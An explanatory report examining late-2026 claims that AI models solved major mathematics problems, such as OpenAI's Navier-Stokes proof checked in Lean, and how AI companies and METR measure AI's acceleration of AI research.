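The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

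The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. Under statements A and B, flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, some flow breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster until its speed is infinite, though its energy stays finite.

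Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official description of the problem, as "thrilled that the problem was solved". Other mathematicians objected to the outside force because they mainly wanted to know whether a fluid can break down by itself, according to Globes' Hebrew-language news report *אחרי סערת OpenAI*. The official rules allow the force, so the objection concerns how interesting the result is rather than whether it answers the question. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, and it is unclear whether the institute has accepted the solution.

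### How Lean checks a proof

It matters who decides whether a proof is correct. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. The model worked without tools in two sessions of four and a half hours each. It solved five of the six problems, and Scientific American reports that it gave no answer to the sixth. Former medallists graded the answers for OpenAI and gave the model 35 points out of 42. Nobody independent had confirmed the score at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

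Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for one of its models, but the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its answers. Their grading is more trustworthy because they also mark the students and had no stake in the result. OpenAI published its solutions, so anyone could mark them again. But even official graders see only the answers a company submits, so they can't tell how many solutions the model wrote for each problem.

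The Olympiad also had a human baseline, and five students scored the full 42 points. Research problems have no such baseline, and few people can grade the answers. OpenAI therefore also published its Navier-Stokes proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematics.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define an even number as 2 times a whole number. Then they state the theorem that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2k for some whole number k. To prove it, they supply k = m + n and cite the arithmetic rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks that the rule applies. If they had supplied k = m × n, Lean would have rejected the proof. Long proofs work the same way, with each step resting on axioms or on theorems that Lean has already checked. Authors can skip a step by typing "sorry",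 so readers need to check that no "sorry" remains and that nobody has added extra axioms.

If the code passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, unless Lean has a bug. This is true whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many wrong proofs came before it, so a reader doesn't have to trust OpenAI on this point.

Lean does not check whether the theorem in the file is the one people wanted to prove, so someone who knows the subject has to read the theorem and every definition it uses. Before 2026, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found singularities in equations of this kind, using forces that were not smooth. If OpenAI's file had accidentally omitted the requirement that the force be smooth, Lean could have accepted a proof that did not meet the Millennium Prize criteria.

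People often get such statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Formal Conjectures, a Google collection of 3,604 statements, has needed 511 fixes.

### A true theorem with an unchecked proof

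The written proof may also differ from the one in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked Astra to write their argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, which confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

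Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof too. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an operation N, which takes a function's derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma gives a limit on the size of the result when N is undone:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \, \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

Controlling the first m derivatives of the result requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of the original function F, but the Lean code requires m + 5.

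The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves with different frequencies, k. Controlling m + 4 derivatives, as the paper does, means each wave is at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4) in size. Undoing N can lower the exponent by one, and taking m derivatives lowers it by m more, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite because the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof controls one more derivative, so it sums terms of 1/(1 + |k|)⁴ instead. The paper's argument may well be right, but the Lean code proves a weaker lemma, so it doesn't confirm that argument.

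Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different limits on an effect of pressure, using different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

One valid proof is enough to settle the Navier-Stokes problem, so the mismatch hardly weakens the claim that AI solved it. It mostly affects mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper, because they can't assume that Lean has checked it.

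### The 722 manuscripts

On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI first named the problems on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a post that accompanied 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most prominent claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a resolution of the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. The list also includes a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, every input at which a certain function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some trivial exceptions.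 OpenAI claims to have proved that none of these inputs has a real part above 7/8. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." The Fields Medal is the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40.

About 42% of the main results had a Lean version in October, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest depended on written arguments. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others.

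*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a significant mistake in each of eleven other OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own reviewers had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the errors are more a reason to distrust individual steps than to reject the results. However, all eleven preprints made claims about central problems, and OpenAI may have reviewed them more carefully than most of the 722.

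It is unclear how many of the results without Lean proofs had been fully checked by outside mathematicians by December. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looks for new mathematical methods in 38 of the families, but its judgements about which are new are only provisional, and it does not certify the proofs.

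A few later claims have had more scrutiny. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem by showing that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand".

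Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had written with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists had certified the proof, while Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team had reported checking that the Lean statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. Both may be right, because at least four mathematicians ran the code successfully, according to Globes, but running the code doesn't check whether the statement matches the hypothesis.

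### Five solutions for $220,000

A published proof doesn't show which problems a model failed to solve. In August, OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried 500 problems at up to $2,000 each to get the ten results, the average cost per solution was up to $100,000.

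OpenAI disclosed in October that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Either way, the model failed on many problems, and the manuscripts alone don't show this.

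Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a much clearer picture, though of Astra and not the unreleased model. It describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

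Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with bigger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Attempts | Solutions | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| the other 63 | 172 | 0 | none |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five important open problems solved. A company that published only the cheapest solution to each problem could truthfully announce that its model had solved them for $617 or less each. That figure could lead a university to underestimate the cost of working through the rest of Bloom's list, on which Astra failed 172 times in a row.

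The model solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so a mathematician could have expected the same result from a single attempt, but one attempt at problem 548 or 571 would probably have failed.

Epoch's 3% score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the model also had to write the proof in Lean before its budget ran out. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, on distances between points in a plane, its written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of that code proved an existing theorem that the paper could cite. Epoch publishes the problems and its testing code, so anyone with the money can repeat the experiment on a commercially available model.

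### Human help and earlier work

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI's advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used. But OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model to replicate the results.

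The famous results may also be unusual. Free Press Journal notes that the work on the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis did not follow the standard procedure, and that people edited the paper for readability. So the three-hour figure doesn't apply to the result that Kontorovich thought worthy of a Fields Medal.

People had a larger role in the Navier-Stokes proof, according to OpenAI's own account. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set its model to work on all six that were still open. It told separate groups of agents to try different versions of each problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

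OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier-Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed the best ideas between groups. They also switched to a better version of the model when it became available. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Nobody outside OpenAI can test how much the staff's decisions mattered, because that would require running the system without those decisions.

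The system also relied on earlier human work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had invented a way to build singularities by combining infinitely many layers of fluid flow, and Fefferman called them the heroes of the story. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. They announced their own result on the Euler equations hours before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI acknowledges that their result on the version with an outside force came first.

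Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's sessions with Codex, its coding tool, and says he got no answer, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Only OpenAI can search its training data, so outsiders can't settle the question. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that the question also affects whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished work.

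A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether an enzyme works, but not whether the idea came from Claude or from scientists talking to it.

Sometimes a supposedly new result has already been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Lean would not have caught this mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

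### Superhuman intelligence or superhuman mathematics

The best argument for superhuman intelligence is the range of the results. Deep Blue could only play chess, but the October manuscripts cover number theory, geometry, mathematical physics and computer science, and few mathematicians could master all four. A model also can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Finding one requires choosing a plan, recognising when it fails and inventing intermediate steps, as people do when they reason about other things. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said after the result on distances in a plane that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

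However, mathematics suits AI training unusually well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that mathematics has precise rules and answers that are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. A developer can't get such clear feedback on whether a model has managed a team well or chosen a sensible policy. Bubeck himself said that the model behind the distances result "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

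A problem may also remain open because few people have worked on it. Epoch says that many Erdős problems attracted little attention and later turned out to be easy. OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", they would have finished the job by the 1990s.

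OpenAI used far more than ten agents on Navier-Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The actual total was lower because the effort started with fewer agents. Even so, the result doesn't show that any one agent is smarter than a leading mathematician.

That may not matter under Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which is based on what a group achieves together. No university could gather 10,000 specialists and have them share their progress instantly. But Bostrom also requires the group to far exceed existing groups across many general fields, and these results are all in mathematics. Even there, the model does only part of a mathematician's work, because mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof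 Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read".

The Navier-Stokes result is therefore strong evidence that a very large system, under some human direction, can prove theorems at a superhuman level, but much weaker evidence of superhuman intelligence in general. OpenAI says the model performed better than any earlier model on the company's benchmarks, but its announcement gives no scores, and outsiders can't test the model on anything else.

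The second half of the Yang-Mills problem, known as the mass gap, would be a better test of whether models can do more than extend human work. Witten believes there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

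## How AI companies measure AI doing AI research

AI companies also want to automate AI research, which matters more for superintelligence than mathematics does because a model that can improve its successors might turn a small lead over people into a very large one. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern". In November, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for that estimate from the public version of METR's assessment.

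### From faster research to superintelligence

Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines can design better machines. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how it would work today. A company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

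An argument from this process to superintelligence needs three premises:

1. AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures are about this premise, and METR tried to estimate the size of the effect.
2. Each better model speeds up research further, and shortages of computing power, data or ideas don't cancel the gains. METR looked for such shortages but was not confident in its answer.
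3. The improvements extend to nearly all cognitive tasks and take AI far beyond people. None of the measures address this.

Evidence that AI speeds up research does not show that the speed-up will grow. Suppose a company needs 12 months to make a certain amount of progress, and AI doubles its pace. If the pace then stays the same, each further step of that size takes six months. If the pace doubles again after every step, the steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and any number of them would fit within a year. A company that has doubled its pace once could be in either situation. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

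Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research by how independently Claude does it. Claude "leads" a piece of work if the work reaches AL4 on the company's autonomy scale, where Claude is in charge and people supervise. Anthropic announced the 26% figure in September, and it is unclear whether the company has published a figure for any month after August.

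The percentage depends on what counts as a unit of work. If Claude leads three tasks that take an hour each and people lead seven that take eight hours each, Claude leads 30% of the tasks but only about 5% of the hours. The percentage also depends on which work is sampled, because coding sessions leave a complete record that a rater can examine, but a conversation about which experiment to run may leave none.

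Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and AI raters can score work too highly, as the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index did. That judge still ranked models in roughly the right order, so the rise in Anthropic's index is probably more reliable than the 26% figure, provided the company used the same raters and instructions in both months.

Even if the rise is real, it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times better at research. If Claude was already doing most of the steps in February while a person chose the approach, a modest improvement in its planning could shift much of the work from assisting to leading. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, gives scores from another internal test, which measures how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model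 2 scored 62.8%. These scores show progress, but much less than the index does.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and without help, and nothing else changed, researchers would still have to do the other 74% and would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if checking Claude's work takes a long time.

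Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from this trend that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures would reach about 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August 2027. But the remaining work is probably harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, so the growth could slow.

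### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from 6 September, uses "research intern" to mean a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had aimed to have one by September and says its measurements show that it succeeded. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

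The post describes how the company's research staff use coding agents, which are models that can write and run programs by themselves. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents across the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The post doesn't specify a pass mark, such as a success rate on three-day tasks.

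These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that OpenAI doesn't make researchers limit their use. They don't measure how much the agents achieve, because an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had much more computing power than in 2025.

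OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since its definition includes human direction and human interns need help too. But the definition refers to tasks of a few days, and four to eight hours is at most one working day. A one-word answer also counts as the same number of interventions as a rescue from a serious mistake. OpenAI didn't compare the agents with actual interns, so "intern" describes a role rather than performance measured against a human baseline.

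The success rates may be too high or too low. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and those may include much of the open-ended research. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, whereas OpenAI describes a general increase. If Naam is right, the agents are doing much more work without becoming much more reliable at it.

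OpenAI's breakdown of its research work is consistent with a limited role for agents. OpenAI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase by August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what they wrote. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

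OpenAI had reasons both to advertise its progress and to play it down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time about the dangers of this acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

### Two rejected papers

Building software for an experiment is easier to automate than deciding whether the experiment answers the question. On CORE-Bench, models have to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. But a model reproducing a paper already has the authors' plan and a known result to aim for.

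Kirgis and colleagues gave agents less information in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They used research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar results.

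Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have worked on a question may dislike an answer that differs from their own. Anthropic also has newer models that nobody outside the company can test. Still, the case studies are useful because people who knew the subject judged the finished research. They suggest that an agent can do nearly all the labour and still not produce research that an expert would accept.

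Anthropic's assessment in the summer was also cautious. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI automation is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez describes the threshold as two years of progress in one, and says Anthropic plans to monitor its AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold.

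In a risk report published in August, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It invited METR to examine this claim.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that a staff survey provided little evidence. For the new assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

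According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of training compute and of gains in efficiency
- headcount, and which staff members had contributed to which improvements
- how much code the company produced and how much it spent on running agents
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously

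METR also interviewed about 15 members of staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

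The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Three unreleased models are important to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Outsiders can't test these models, which show the acceleration most clearly. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

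Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research vary greatly with what people count. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes that coding agents alone have at least doubled a researcher's output. For instance, if output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would mean twice the research. Others at METR disagree with him.

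According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. The article also cites Anthropic's technical report on a model called Haiku 5.5, which had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. That figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer unreleased models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Whose figure |
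|---|---|---|
| up to 12 times | how much faster staff think they work | Anthropic staff |
| 8 times | code merged per day | Anthropic |
| more than 2 times | a researcher's total output | Kwa |
| 1.9 times | growth in benchmark scores | METR |
| 1.7 times | growth in benchmark scores, without the newest models | Anthropic |
| 1.4 times | growth in benchmark scores, with all developers' models in the analysis | METR, as reported by Bot Mutiny |

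The largest numbers measure individual activity, and the smaller ones measure how much the company benefits from it. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

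According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because tests understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal growth would have been 20% faster than the growth in that period, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

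The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, so "twice as fast" means only twice as many points a year. A point near the top may represent more or less ability than one near the bottom.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this is very uncertain. According to Rodriguez, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these factors could explain why it lasted.

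Benchmark growth picked up around October 2025, but it is hard to establish whether AI's work on research was the cause. By Anthropic's own index, Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the late-2025 pickup. Anthropic staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which the share of work Claude "leads" wouldn't measure.

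Suppose again that Anthropic's models used to gain ten points a year and now gain 19. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra nine points, the models would gain 11.8 points a year without it, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could therefore be moving nearly twice as fast as before even though AI had not doubled its speed. If progress were instead 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, which are METR's outer figures, the same calculation would give a speedup from AI of about 1.2 or 2.1 times.

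That supports Anthropic's August statement but doesn't settle whether the company has crossed its threshold, which depends on the overall pace and a plausible link to AI. In her article, Cotra judges that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Days earlier, Anthropic had told investors in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

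The private version of Anthropic's August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given so much uncertainty, but the public version's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would have led many readers to imagine a much lower number.

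METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

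### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

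Readers can see METR's conclusions and the growth in benchmark scores, but most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is missing. Someone who thought the true figure was 40% could not find where METR went wrong. Infobae reports that METR admits the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, which made it difficult even for the people who saw it.

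Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR saw no evidence that a lack of algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion. The question of bottlenecks matters more for superintelligence than whether the pace has already doubled, because bottlenecks could determine whether the acceleration compounds.

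Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

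This argument is reasonable because records of which training methods worked would help a competitor. But it also applies to almost all the evidence a critic would need. A researcher who doubts METR's estimate can only ask METR about it, whereas mathematicians can download OpenAI's Lean proof and check it themselves.

There are still good reasons to trust METR's honesty. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free access to its models. It also reached conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, and Anthropic let it publish them. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But honest researchers can misread ambiguous data, and other experts normally catch such mistakes by looking at the same data.

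McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its threshold. It is unclear whether Anthropic has done so. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

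## What outsiders can check, and with what access

METR could estimate the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic let METR's staff into the company. Most people who want to check a company's claims have only the product it sells and the documents it publishes. These are enough to test only some claims about human-level or superhuman AI.

### Four levels of access

Anyone can use a released model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it questions. The developer decides which version users get and how much they can use it.

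Evaluators who test a model before release may also get higher usage limits, versions without some of the safety filters, and reasoning that customers don't see. Evaluators with access to weights or internals can examine the calculations inside the model, train it further, or compare checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Those who can see documents and logs and talk to staff can find out how the company built and tested the model, and what the company left out of its announcement.

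| Claim | Public use of a released model | Deeper testing before release | Weights or internals | Documents, logs and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | rerun public tests while the version is on sale | run private tests with settings the evaluator chooses | confirm which model produced the score | search the training data for test questions, and count unreported runs |
| A comparison with humans | test the model against people the outsider recruits | do the same before launch, with fewer restrictions | adds little | check how the company chose its people and tasks |
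| A claim about an unreleased model | inspect published output, such as a proof | test the abilities in question | confirm that the same model produced the published output | check the prompts, the failures and how much people helped |
| A claim about the pace of progress | compare released models only | add the newest model to the comparison | run the same tests on old and new models | investigate what caused a change of pace |

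Outsiders can compare a model with humans without much access. The hard part is finding and paying suitable people, which doesn't require the company's help. ARC Prize recruited hundreds of people to play its games, and the only access it needed was the ability to run GPT-6 Astra on the same task. Checking claims about the pace of progress requires the most access, because a company's newest models and the information about why they improved are inside the company.

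### What a closed company withholds

Without the training data, outsiders can't tell how much contamination raised a score. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of a test's questions and has a probability *p* of solving each of the others. Its expected score is

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,p$$

If the score is 84% and nothing leaked, the model's real success rate is also 84%. If a fifth of the answers leaked, its real rate is 80%, and if half leaked, it is 68%. An outsider knows the score but not how many answers leaked, so they can't tell which of these rates is correct.

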